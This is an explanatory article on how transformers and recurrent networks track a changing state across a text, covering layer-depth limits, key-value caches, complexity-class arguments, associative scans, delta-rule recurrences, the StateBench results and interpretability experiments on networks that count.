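# Incremental state tracking versus per-position recomputation in transformers

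## What a transformer can pass from one token to the next

Incremental state tracking and per-position recomputation are two ways a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can follow a text about a changing situation. In incremental tracking, the network keeps a description of the situation and updates it at every event. In per-position recomputation, it works out the situation from the earlier text at each point where the answer matters, without keeping a description. Researchers have looked for both in networks that count, play board games or read stories about objects, and many of their results fall somewhere between the two.

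In a short story, a coin lies under the left-hand cup of three. Mira swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, then the left and right cups. A reader who tracks the coin incrementally updates its position after each swap, first to "middle", then "right", then "left", and can forget each swap once it is over. A reader who recomputes waits for the question, then goes back to the opening line and traces the coin through all three swaps. Both answer "left", so you can't tell from the answer alone which method was used.

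The state of a situation is whatever one has to know in order to say what the next event will lead to. Here it is the coin's place. If xₜ is the event at step t, incremental tracking means computing

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

the new state from the old state and the latest event. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, start from this formula and argue that the transformer's design suits it badly. Their argument turns on the route that information takes through the network.

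### How the network processes a text

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has one position in the sequence. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector at a position as input and adds its result to it, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

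Each layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention as the only component that does so. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the querying position. In a language model, attention is causal, which means a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

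Write h(l, t) for the vector at position t after layer l, and h(0, t) for the token's own vector before any layer has touched it. Then

h(l, t) = Fₗ( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) ),

where Fₗ stands for everything that layer l does. Since no position reads a later one, the vectors at position 5 stay the same however the text continues after position 5. A model that generates text token by token can therefore store the keys and values of earlier positions and use them again. This store is the key-value cache. It has separate entries for each layer, and layer l consults only the entries of layer l. The output of the top layer never enters it: that output serves to predict the next token and then has no further use.

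### Probes and activation patching

Most of the evidence about what these vectors contain comes from two methods. One is probing, which trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a given fact from the vectors. To probe for the coin's location, an experimenter would run the network on thousands of cup stories, save the vector at one layer and position, and train the classifier to predict the location from that vector. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the vector contains the location in readable form, but the network may not use it. The probe also doesn't show how the network computed the location. If it reads "left" after the last swap, the network could have updated an earlier "right" or worked out the location from the list of swaps.

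Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an internal vector. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies a vector from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an extreme version on a small model with 30 layers. One prompt asked for the capital of Australia and the other for the language of France. They replaced the French prompt's residual stream at a single layer with the Australian one. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same output probabilities as in the Australian run. This follows from the formula above, because the vectors at one layer determine everything that the layers above compute. Patching is more informative when the experimenter replaces a single vector, such as the one at the second swap, and checks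 whether the coin's reported place changes.

### Why a state that changes step by step must climb

Suppose layer l finishes computing the state sₜ₋₁ at position t−1, so the state is part of that layer's output, h(l, t−1). Position t needs this state to compute sₜ, but layer l at position t reads h(l−1, t−1), which was computed before layer l ran and doesn't contain the finished state. The lowest layer that reads h(l, t−1) is layer l+1, so sₜ can appear at layer l+1 at the earliest. Each further update moves the state up at least one more layer, so after n updates it is at least n layers above where it started. Eventually the state reaches the top layer and can't be updated further, which Mozer and colleagues describe as topping out of the model.

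The low layers at position t cannot access the state computed at position t−1, because it is stored in the cache entries of a high layer. This is true even during text generation, when the model finishes position t−1 before it begins position t and the state is already in memory.

Now give the cup story to a network with two layers, and let the opening line and each swap take up one position.

| | Coin starts left | Swap left and middle | Swap middle and right | Swap left and right |
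|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | | | coin is right | would need a layer 3 |
| After layer 1 | | coin is middle | | |
| Input | coin is left | swap | swap | swap |

At the position of the first swap, layer 1 reads the coin's location, "left", from the preceding input and applies the swap to get "middle". At the next position, layer 1 cannot use "middle" because it is layer 1's own output, but layer 2 can, and it computes "right". The third and last update fails because it has to start from "right", and the two-layer model has no later layer to read it.

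The limit applies only to this procedure, and the same two layers can get the coin right by combining events in a different order. At the last position, layer 1 reads the final two swaps as raw inputs and merges them into a single rearrangement, which sends whatever is in the middle to the left. Layer 2 then fetches "middle" from the position of the opening swap, applies the merged rearrangement and arrives at "left". The network never had to represent the coin's place after two swaps. Computer scientists call this an associative scan. It combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so n updates need only about log n layers. Mozer and colleagues illustrate it with parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Layer 1 works out the parity of pairs of digits, layer 2 of groups of four, and so on. A thousand digits therefore need about ten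 layers, while step-by-step updating would need about a thousand.

A transformer can sometimes work around its limited depth. One sufficiently wide layer could take in all the raw tokens and, in effect, look up the answer. With three starting places and three possible swaps per event, there are only 81 cup stories with three swaps, but there are 177,147 with ten, so memorising answers soon becomes impractical. If the narrator says at the end that the coin is now on the left, the network only has to retrieve that remark, and Mozer and colleagues credit much of the transformer's success to its ability to turn tracking into retrieval. They add that a state can have separate parts. When a story moves two people around a house, the network can track both in parallel, so the depth it needs depends on the longest chain of dependent updates, not on the total number of events. The limit would disappear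 if the network had connections from late layers back to early ones, which an ordinary transformer lacks, or if the model wrote out intermediate results as tokens and read them back in.

### What the cache holds and what later positions do with it

Discussions of memory in transformers often run together three claims:

- Everything in the cache could be recomputed from the tokens.
- Later positions read results that the network computed at earlier positions.
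- The network keeps a full state and updates it as the text goes on.

Qasim and colleagues proved that the cache is recomputable in the common design that normalises each vector before a layer processes it. A key or value at layer l is computed from the residual vector entering that layer by normalising it, multiplying it by a weight matrix and, for keys, applying a rotation that depends only on the position. These operations are fixed, so anyone who has the residual vectors can repeat them. Each layer's residual vectors are computed from those one layer down, and the vectors entering the first layer depend only on the tokens.

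They also checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with its cache, then generated them again without it, reprocessing the whole text at every step and always choosing the most likely next token. All 30 tokens matched on all six models. Generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

Their shortcut of rebuilding keys from saved residual vectors failed on one model, Gemma 3-4B. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, and the rotation of a key depends on the token's place in that window. Rebuilding keys without this information lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the score expected from guessing. The full rerun from the tokens had matched on Gemma too, so the problem was the missing position information. *AnchorKV*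 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the method. They saved residual vectors at selected layers, replayed the layers in between, and recovered the cache bit for bit on 12 models from six families. For Gemma, they also kept the window information. Recomputing the keys of a high layer from a vector saved at a low one requires running every layer in between over the whole preceding text.

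The transformer architecture lets later positions read results computed at earlier ones, and simple cases of this are well known. *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* describes induction heads, pairs of attention heads in different layers that continue a repeated pattern, so after A B … A they predict B. The head in the lower layer copies information into the residual stream, and the head in the higher layer needs that information to find its target.

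Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) give a more striking demonstration in *Latent Introspection*. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and fixed the wording of an opening exchange in advance. While the model built its cache for that exchange, they added a vector representing a concept, such as death or programming, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cached keys and values.

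When the prompt included a document explaining how such information could reach later tokens, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers also gave the model a list of nine concepts to choose from and read its choice from a late layer. In the best of 24 prompting conditions, they recovered 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. They recovered programming almost every time but never cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a lingering trace of the injected vector might explain these results without the model monitoring its own states, but even such a trace would be information passed from earlier tokens to later ones.

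The experiment is consistent with the proof that the cache is recomputable. The injection made the cache depend on something besides the tokens, so rebuilding it from the same text alone would lose the injection's effect. Without an intervention, as in ordinary use, the tokens fully determine the cached vectors, and later positions can still read them, much as subtotals in a spreadsheet are calculated from the entries and still used by the cells below.

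Neither fact is enough to tell whether the network updates a full state. A three-layer network could carry the coin's place from swap to swap, while the two-layer network above merges swaps and skips a state. Both networks read earlier internal results and have caches that one could delete and rebuild, but only the three-layer network revises a full state at every event. To distinguish the two methods in a trained model, one has to find out what it stores at each position and which of those vectors its answers depend on.

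### Whether anything persists between tokens

Researchers disagree about what these facts imply for memory in language models. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tokens are the only thing that lasts from one step of generation to the next. The paper is about the reasoning that models produce before an answer, but its formula covers all generated text. The model is a function M that takes the sequence Sₖ and returns one more token, so Sₖ₊₁ is Sₖ with M(Sₖ) appended. The paper compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. It says the cache saves time but carries nothing beyond what could be recomputed from the tokens. On this account, each prefix of the text is a discrete snapshot from which the model starts over.

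The contrary emphasis owes much to an essay by Janus, who posts on X as @repligate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite it as *How information flows through transformers* (2025), and the document in their prompts summarises it. Janus describes the residual stream as carrying information up through the layers, while keys and values carry it sideways across positions. Information moving up n layers and across m positions can take those steps in any order, which gives C(m+n, n) paths, the number of ways to choose n items from m+n. There are three paths for one layer and two positions, and more than 10²⁹ for thirty layers and a hundred positions. Janus concludes that language models could, in principle, have access to their own earlier internal states.

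The count of 10²⁹ paths is correct, but none of them contains more than 31 moves between tokens, because every path to a later token goes through the same stack of layers and attention can move information sideways only once per layer. The many paths help a network deliver earlier results in many forms, but they don't lengthen the chain of updates a state can go through on the way. The essay is therefore consistent with the constraint that each update takes one layer. Janus leaves open how models use these paths in practice.

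vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, from the introspection team, make the strongest claim for persistence. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, they write that "transformers are stateful within a conversation" and that their experiment contradicts the common belief that nothing persists between tokens. They also concede that a provider could throw the cache away and recompute it with no difference to the model. Levy and colleagues, who take the opposing view, make the same point about recomputation. The two groups seem to agree on the mechanics and to differ over the word "persist". Nothing persists in ordinary use if the word means carrying information that the text lacks, but much does if it means that later computation depends on the results of earlier computation. The whiteboard picture is somewhat misleading here, because a person with no memory might read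 the board differently each time. Causal attention guarantees that a transformer going over the same words produces exactly the same internal results at each of them, and every later position can draw on those results.

This affects whether an AI's processing can be called continuous. Janus suggests that transformers probably experience memory as continuous in time, while Levy and colleagues emphasize the separate snapshots. The architecture supports continuity in a modest sense, since earlier internal results feed into later ones throughout a text. Continuity in a fuller sense would require a single state that persists from token to token and is updated along the way. A transformer of fixed depth can do this only for as many successive updates as it has available layers, and whether trained models do it even within that limit is an empirical question.

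## What fixed depth allows and forbids in tracking state

Because a state moves up through the layers as it is updated, a transformer cannot update it one event at a time for more events than its layers allow. The two-layer network avoided this limit by merging swaps first. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a fairly detailed answer to whether a better method could track any situation over a text of any length with the same few layers. Fixed depth is enough for some kinds of change and very probably not for others, though the second claim depends on an unproved conjecture.

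### Circuits of constant and of growing depth

The theory describes computations as circuits, in which gates combine bits and pass the results to further gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 when at least a set number of them are 1. The depth must be the same for inputs of every length, but the number of gates can grow with the length, up to some fixed power of it. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

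Constant depth is enough to compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0. A first row of eight threshold gates checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. It has four, so the first four gates output 1 and the others output 0. A gate in the second row adds these outputs with alternating signs and gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, which means "even". For an odd count, the sum would be 1. A string of a million digits needs a million gates in the first row, but still only two rows.

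William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ if its precision is limited to about log n bits per number, where n is the input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) explains this choice by noting that log n bits are enough to represent positions in the text and to average evenly over all of them. Constant-depth threshold circuits can do each layer's arithmetic on such numbers, so a fixed stack of layers has a fixed total depth. The cache does not change this, because the circuit already includes the computation at every position, and so the results stored at earlier tokens.

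### Five objects and an unproved inequality

Tracking shuffled objects is the hard case. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and these rearrangements, with the rule for combining two into one, form the group S₅. The word problem of S₅ is to find the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is complete for NC¹. This means that it belongs to NC¹ and that very simple circuits, shallow enough to fit inside TC⁰, can translate every other problem in NC¹, such as evaluating a logical formula, into it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses permutations as its model of state tracking for this reason.

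Suppose a fixed-depth, limited-precision transformer could correctly compose rearrangements of five objects in sequences of any length. The word problem of S₅ would then be in TC⁰. Since every problem in NC¹ translates into it, all of NC¹ would be in TC⁰, and the two classes would be equal. Hence, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no such transformer exists. This argument is broader than the one about climbing states because it covers every procedure the network might use, but it is also weaker because it relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which the climbing argument does not need.

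Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but this seems to have been still unproven at the end of November 2026. That month Anthropic posted a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question of P versus NP, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) covers a new lower bound on the size of ordinary circuits, but it concerns a problem in AC⁰, a class contained in TC⁰, so it can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹ either. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described superpolynomial lower bounds against general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem, and on 18 November Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*,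 still called the separation a conjecture. The question may not stay open for long, since Aaronson (2026) wrote a week after Lee, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that even a proof of P ≠ NP no longer felt far off.

### Why three cups are easier than five

The cup story from the previous section has only three places, and for three places constant depth is enough. Number them 0 for left, 1 for middle and 2 for right, and count modulo 3, so that 3 is the same as 0. Swapping left and middle then moves a coin from place x to place 1 − x. Swapping middle and right moves it to 0 − x, and swapping left and right moves it to 2 − x. Mira makes these three swaps in that order, and the coin starts at 0, so it ends at

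2 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 3,

which is 0, the left-hand cup. For a longer story the formula gets longer but no deeper. It remains a single sum with alternating signs, and a network can add up all the terms at once without knowing where the coin was in between.

The trick works because the rearrangements of three objects break down into two simple counters, one modulo 2 (the alternating sign) and one modulo 3. Groups that break down in this way are called solvable. The rearrangements of four objects are also solvable, but those of five are not. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) gives the general form of Barrington's theorem, which covers the word problem of every fixed group that is not solvable.

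Bingbin Liu and colleagues extended this idea to automata in 2022. An automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), that gives the next state from the current one and the latest input. A shortcut, in their terms, computes the automaton's answer with far fewer layers than there are inputs, as in the alternating sum. Constant-depth shortcuts exist when the groups involved are solvable. According to Lee's summary, however, the shortcuts that trained models learn work at the lengths seen in training but fail on longer inputs.

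*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* further sorts finite-state problems by the kind of change they involve. It relies on Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem, which breaks any finite system of updates into a few basic types, roughly like factoring a number into primes. Each type has an example in programming.

| Kind of change | Example | What a fixed-depth transformer can do at every length |
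|---|---|---|
| Write once | x is 4 and never changes | All such problems, even with a fixed number of bits |
| Overwrite | x is 4, later x is 2 | Some but not all, with extra precision only inside attention |
| Change relative to the old value | x becomes x + 5, modulo some number | All, with log n bits and an idealised form of attention |
| Exchange | x and y swap values | Not all, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

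Each row includes the problems in the rows above it. The idealised attention in the third row attends equally to the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. It is still an open question whether ordinary softmax attention with log n bits can do as much. The table also shows that TC⁰ is a loose upper bound. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits regardless of text length, and under the strictest model of such arithmetic, transformers cannot track even plain overwriting over unlimited lengths.

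### The associative scan in full

A transformer can track all four kinds of change if its number of layers can grow with log n, using an associative scan. For example, to check whether the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 has an even number of ones, the first layer adds the digits in pairs, modulo 2, and gets 1 0 1 0. The second layer adds these results in the same way and gets 1 1. The third gets 0, so the number of ones is even.

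A transformer has to do slightly more, because it may need the answer at every position and not just the last. Li and colleagues write the rule for one layer as

h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1),

where h(t, l) is the result at position t after layer l, and the dot stands for combining two results in order. Each position takes its own result from the layer below and joins it to the result from one place back in layer 1, two places back in layer 2 and four places back in layer 3. Near the start of the text, where there is nothing that far back, it keeps what it has.

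| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 (last eight digits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 (last four digits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 (last two digits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 1, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 hold the pairwise results 1, 0, 1 and 0. After layer 2, positions 4 and 8 both hold 1. Each position in the top row holds the parity of everything read up to that point.

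The same wiring works for permutations, with a different operation. Two rearrangements of five objects combine into a third, which the network could look up in a 120-by-120 table. The events must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, since (ab)(cd) and ((ab)c)d give the same result. This property, associativity, holds for any finite-state update, because each event can be treated as a map from old states to new ones, and maps combine associatively.

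The middle layers hold the combined effect of a stretch of events, which is easily mistaken for a state. After layer 2, position 8 holds the combined effect of events 5 to 8, which does not depend on where the objects stood after event 4. The combined effect becomes a state only when the stretch reaches back to the first event.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a depth of about log n is enough to recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern a finite automaton can check, and to decide whether two points in a network of n points are connected. Mozer and colleagues describe log n layers as both sufficient and necessary for these tasks, though for regular languages the claim that a fixed number of layers would fail again depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. They also cite Fagnou and colleagues (2024), who proved that tracking an entity through n changes of state requires log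 n + 1 layers and obtained experimental results consistent with this. Because log n grows slowly, twenty layers can cover about a million events if one layer is enough for each round of merging.

Mozer and colleagues warn that the log-depth proof shows only that suitable weights can be constructed, not that training will find them. Parity, for example, has a two-row circuit, but changing any single digit changes the answer, and Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin found in 2024 that transformers have trouble learning functions this sensitive. Finding out which algorithm a trained model ends up with takes experiments, and Li and colleagues attempt this directly in their work on permutations.

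### Recurrent networks with the same limit

Recurrent networks carry a memory from each token to the next within a layer, so an update doesn't require another layer. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba, which have become popular alternatives to attention, are recurrent in this sense. But Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that S4 and Mamba are also confined to TC⁰.

The reason is that their updates are simple. At each token, Mamba multiplies each number in its memory by its own factor and then adds something new. After n tokens, each number is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight is a product of factors. The order of multiplication doesn't change these products, and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute long products of numbers and sums of those products. S4 is simpler still, because it applies the same update at every token. So although the memory passes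 from token to token, a shallow circuit could compute its final value without computing each intermediate value in turn. Swaps are different because their order matters. Swapping left and middle and then middle and right gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

To get past the limit, the update has to mix the numbers in memory with one another. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design from 2024, does this with the rule

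Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ.

Here S is a memory matrix, k is a unit vector used as an address, v is the content to write there, α is a gate that can fade the whole memory, and β sets the strength of the write. The bracket multiplies the memory's content in the direction of k by 1 − β and everything else by 1, and these two factors are its eigenvalues. When β = 1, the update overwrites the old content at the address with v.

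Designers originally kept β between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues could not be negative. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues (2025) showed that letting β go up to 2 makes negative eigenvalues possible. Suppose the memory has one slot per cup, with a 1 where the coin is and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that k has the entry 1/√2 at one cup and −1/√2 at another, and that the update writes nothing new. With β = 2, the eigenvalue is −1 and the update swaps the two slots exactly, so 1 and 0 become 0 and 1. With β = 1, the update averages them, so both become ½ and the memory no longer shows which cup has the coin.

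Each such update makes one swap, but rearranging five objects can take four swaps. In 2025, Julien Siems and colleagues introduced DeltaProduct, which applies several of these updates at each token. RWKV-7, a recurrent language model from the same year, uses a more general version of the delta rule, and its developers proved that it can recognise every regular language. By 2026, Merrill and colleagues had shown the same for Gated DeltaNet with the wider range of β, even at fixed precision. These models are still practical to train in parallel because matrix multiplication is associative, so the hardware can multiply the matrices in groups.

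Negative eigenvalues may matter less for state tracking than they first seemed to. Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks without them cannot track parity, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues that recognises strings of even length, though the construction relies on rounding. What else such networks can track is an open question.

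The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of tracking problems for all four kinds of change. The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the write-once and overwriting problems at the trained lengths. With rotary position encoding they held up to about ten times the training length, but without position encoding they got worse as soon as the sequences got longer. They never fully learned the problems with swaps, even at the trained lengths. Gated DeltaNets generalised perfectly on everything except swaps, which they solved perfectly only at the trained lengths. On longer swap sequences, the version with negative eigenvalues held up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them failed immediately. Hybrids, which alternate attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers,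 behaved much like Gated DeltaNets.

This order is roughly what the theory predicts, but it did not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model whose recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues, can in principle represent every problem in the benchmark. But on problems with swaps, both it and the purely attention-based Olmo-3 chose among five possible answers no better than chance at every length. Evidently, training on general text alone doesn't teach a model to track state, even when its architecture allows it.

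### What the limits mean for a short story

The theorems concern a single model that has to be right on inputs of any length, but real stories have limited length. A scan handles ten swaps in four layers, and a model with 64 layers, like the Qwen model in the injection experiments, could track thousands of dependent events even if every merge took several layers. Step-by-step updating would run out of layers after a few dozen events, but many stories have fewer than that. Either method could therefore be enough for everyday text in a deep model, and we can't tell from the complexity results which one the model uses.

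Ordinary stories also contain fewer hard changes than a shell game does, because they often give an object's new location directly. Computer code is more demanding. StateBench took programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. Most programs had either very few such steps or very many. High sensitivity is typical of swaps, but simple counters have it too, and constant depth is enough for counters. The result is therefore good evidence that code often needs more than overwriting, but weaker evidence that it often needs anything as hard as S₅.

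Models also fail on tasks where a depth limit could not be the cause. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B short sequences of rearrangements of five objects and asked for the resulting order, without letting the model write out its reasoning. With two rearrangements, it was right in 3 of 100 cases, while random guessing among the 120 possible orders would be right about once. It usually repeated the latest rearrangement. Combining two rearrangements takes one step of a scan, so the model had far more layers than the task needs. When it could write intermediate steps, which give a transformer extra sequential computation, it got 96 of 100 right. Lee notes that the asymptotic bound does not establish what causes errors on finite inputs, and it clearly did not cause these.

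Reading the events was not the problem either. A model with only 0.8 billion parameters got just 2 of 299 two-event sequences right on its own. Lee trained a small selector to identify each rearrangement from that model's internal vectors, and an ordinary program outside the model composed the rearrangements. Together, the selector and the program got every event right in all 299 sequences of 43,687 events each.

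The strongest current models show a similar mismatch with the theory. On StateBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on write-once and overwriting problems, but dropped to chance on both swaps and counters once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. If the boundary between TC⁰ and NC¹ explained these failures, the models should have kept solving the counter problems.

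## Counting: recurrent networks keep a tally and small transformers recount

Counting is one of the simplest cases of tracking state, because the whole state is a single number. A recurrent network can add one to a stored number at every token, while a transformer can attend to all the tokens at once. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks of both kinds on the same counting task. Most of their recurrent networks kept a running count, but the transformers recounted at every token.

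### The task and three programs that solve it

Peter Gordon used a version of the task in 2004 to test people whose language has no number words. In the version for networks, the input is a start token, then 1 to 20 demonstration tokens (D), then a trigger token (T). The network has to produce one response token (R) for each demonstration token, then an end token. The sequences contain no numerals, so the network never gets a label for the quantity. Grant and colleagues left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could generalise. In the main version of the task, the demonstrations are a random mix of three token types that all count the same.

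The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, in which learned gates control how much of the memory vector changes at each token. The transformers had two layers, each with one attention head. Grant and colleagues trained five copies of each network and analysed those that got more than 99% of sequences right.

They compared the networks with three short programs. The Up-Down program keeps one number, the Count, which goes up by one at each demonstration and down by one at each response. It also records which phase it is in, and it stops when the Count reaches 0 in the response phase. The Up-Up program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two numbers are equal. The Context-Distributed program gives each demonstration a value of +1 and each response a value of −1, and at every step it adds up the values of all the tokens so far instead of keeping a running total.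 With three demonstrations, the programs run as follows.

| Token just read | Start | D | D | D | T | R | R | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down: Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Up-Up: demonstrations, responses | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Context-Distributed: value of this token | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Context-Distributed: sum of all values so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

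All three programs produce the end token after the third response. The sums in the last row match the counts in the first, so a probe can't distinguish between these two programs. If the probe reads "2" after the first response, the network may have subtracted 1 from a stored 3 or computed 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.

### Finding a count that can be edited

If a network runs the Up-Down program, some part of its memory vector represents the Count, and changing that part should change how many responses follow. That part is hard to find because networks tend to spread one fact over many entries. In an LSTM with a 20-entry memory vector, two entries closely tracked the count, but copying both from one sequence into another produced the right behaviour only 39.9% of the time.

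Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to find such parts, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They explain it with a two-neuron network that should output "true" only when both inputs are 1. The first neuron computes 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, the second computes 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the network outputs "true" if the two results add up to more than 1.8.

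Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and an experimenter wants the network to behave as if the first input were 1. Copying the first neuron's value from a run in which both inputs were 1 gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer wrongly stays "false". The edit fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of neuron values by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, one for each input. If the experimenter copies the first coordinate instead and rotates back, the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

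For longer vectors, the edit is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − M) Q h_target + M Q h_source],

where Q is a rotation and M selects the coordinates to copy. The search learns Q by gradient descent. For each training example, the experimenter works out what the program would do if one of its variables took a value from another sequence, and the search adjusts Q until the network does the same. The score is the share of new swaps after which the network behaves as the program predicts, called interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues trained on 10,000 swaps and tested on 1,000, and a swap succeeded only if every remaining token that the task determined was correct.

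For example, a network that has read one demonstration, the trigger, and one response has a Count of 0 and should stop. If the experimenter replaces that Count with the Count from a sequence of three demonstrations and leaves the phase alone, the Up-Down program would produce three more responses before stopping.

On the main task, the GRUs behaved as the Up-Down program predicts after 94.6% of Count swaps, and the LSTMs did so after 99.3%. For the two counts of the Up-Up program, the scores were only 42% to 54%. The transformers scored 11% to 13% on the Up-Down Count. A plot of one GRU's memory vectors is also consistent with the Up-Down program. The vectors moved along a line during the demonstrations, jumped sideways at the trigger and came back along a parallel line during the responses.

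GRUs were harder to interpret when demonstrations and responses used the same token. The Up-Down Count's score fell to 37% for GRUs but was still 95.8% for LSTMs. In one of these GRUs, the memory vector jumped back at the trigger to the start of a second line, then moved forward again at a speed that depended on the number of demonstrations. Grant and colleagues wrote a fourth program to imitate this, but it scored only 58.1%.

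When the researchers allowed any invertible linear map in place of a rotation, these GRUs scored above 95% on both the Up-Down and the Up-Up variables. The high scores show that an experimenter can find and edit a count in the network's memory. They don't show which program the network follows, because a map this flexible can compute the Count by subtracting one of the Up-Up totals from the other.

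Even in the clear cases, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the networks' counts are not quite like integers in a computer program. The failures may arise because the networks get more training on small numbers, which they pass through on the way to every large one. People's performance on many number tasks also depends on the size of the numbers and the distance between them.

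### Replacing a transformer's whole vector

The low transformer scores could mean that the search failed to find the count. Grant and colleagues therefore ran a second test, hidden-state substitution, which doesn't depend on finding the right coordinates. They replaced the transformer's entire vector after layer 1 at one response token with the vector from a response token in another sequence. In a two-layer transformer, a running count would have to be in this vector for later positions to use it, because no later layer reads the output of layer 2.

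Suppose the original sequence has three demonstrations and one response so far, leaving two responses to produce. The replacement vector comes from a sequence with three demonstrations and two responses, where one remains. If the network continues from a count in the vector, it should produce one more response and stop. If it counts the tokens again, the substitution should make no difference at later positions, and the network should still produce two.

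In 96.4% of cases, the transformers continued as if nothing had happened. They used rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text.

A state is Markovian if it contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. A recurrent network's memory has to be Markovian because the network has no other access to earlier tokens. Grant and colleagues call the transformers' solution anti-Markovian because it doesn't rely on such a cumulative state.

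The architecture made much of this result unavoidable. Each layer can update a running count only once, so two layers are far too few to carry a count through twenty tokens. Grant and colleagues formally prove this limit of one update per layer.

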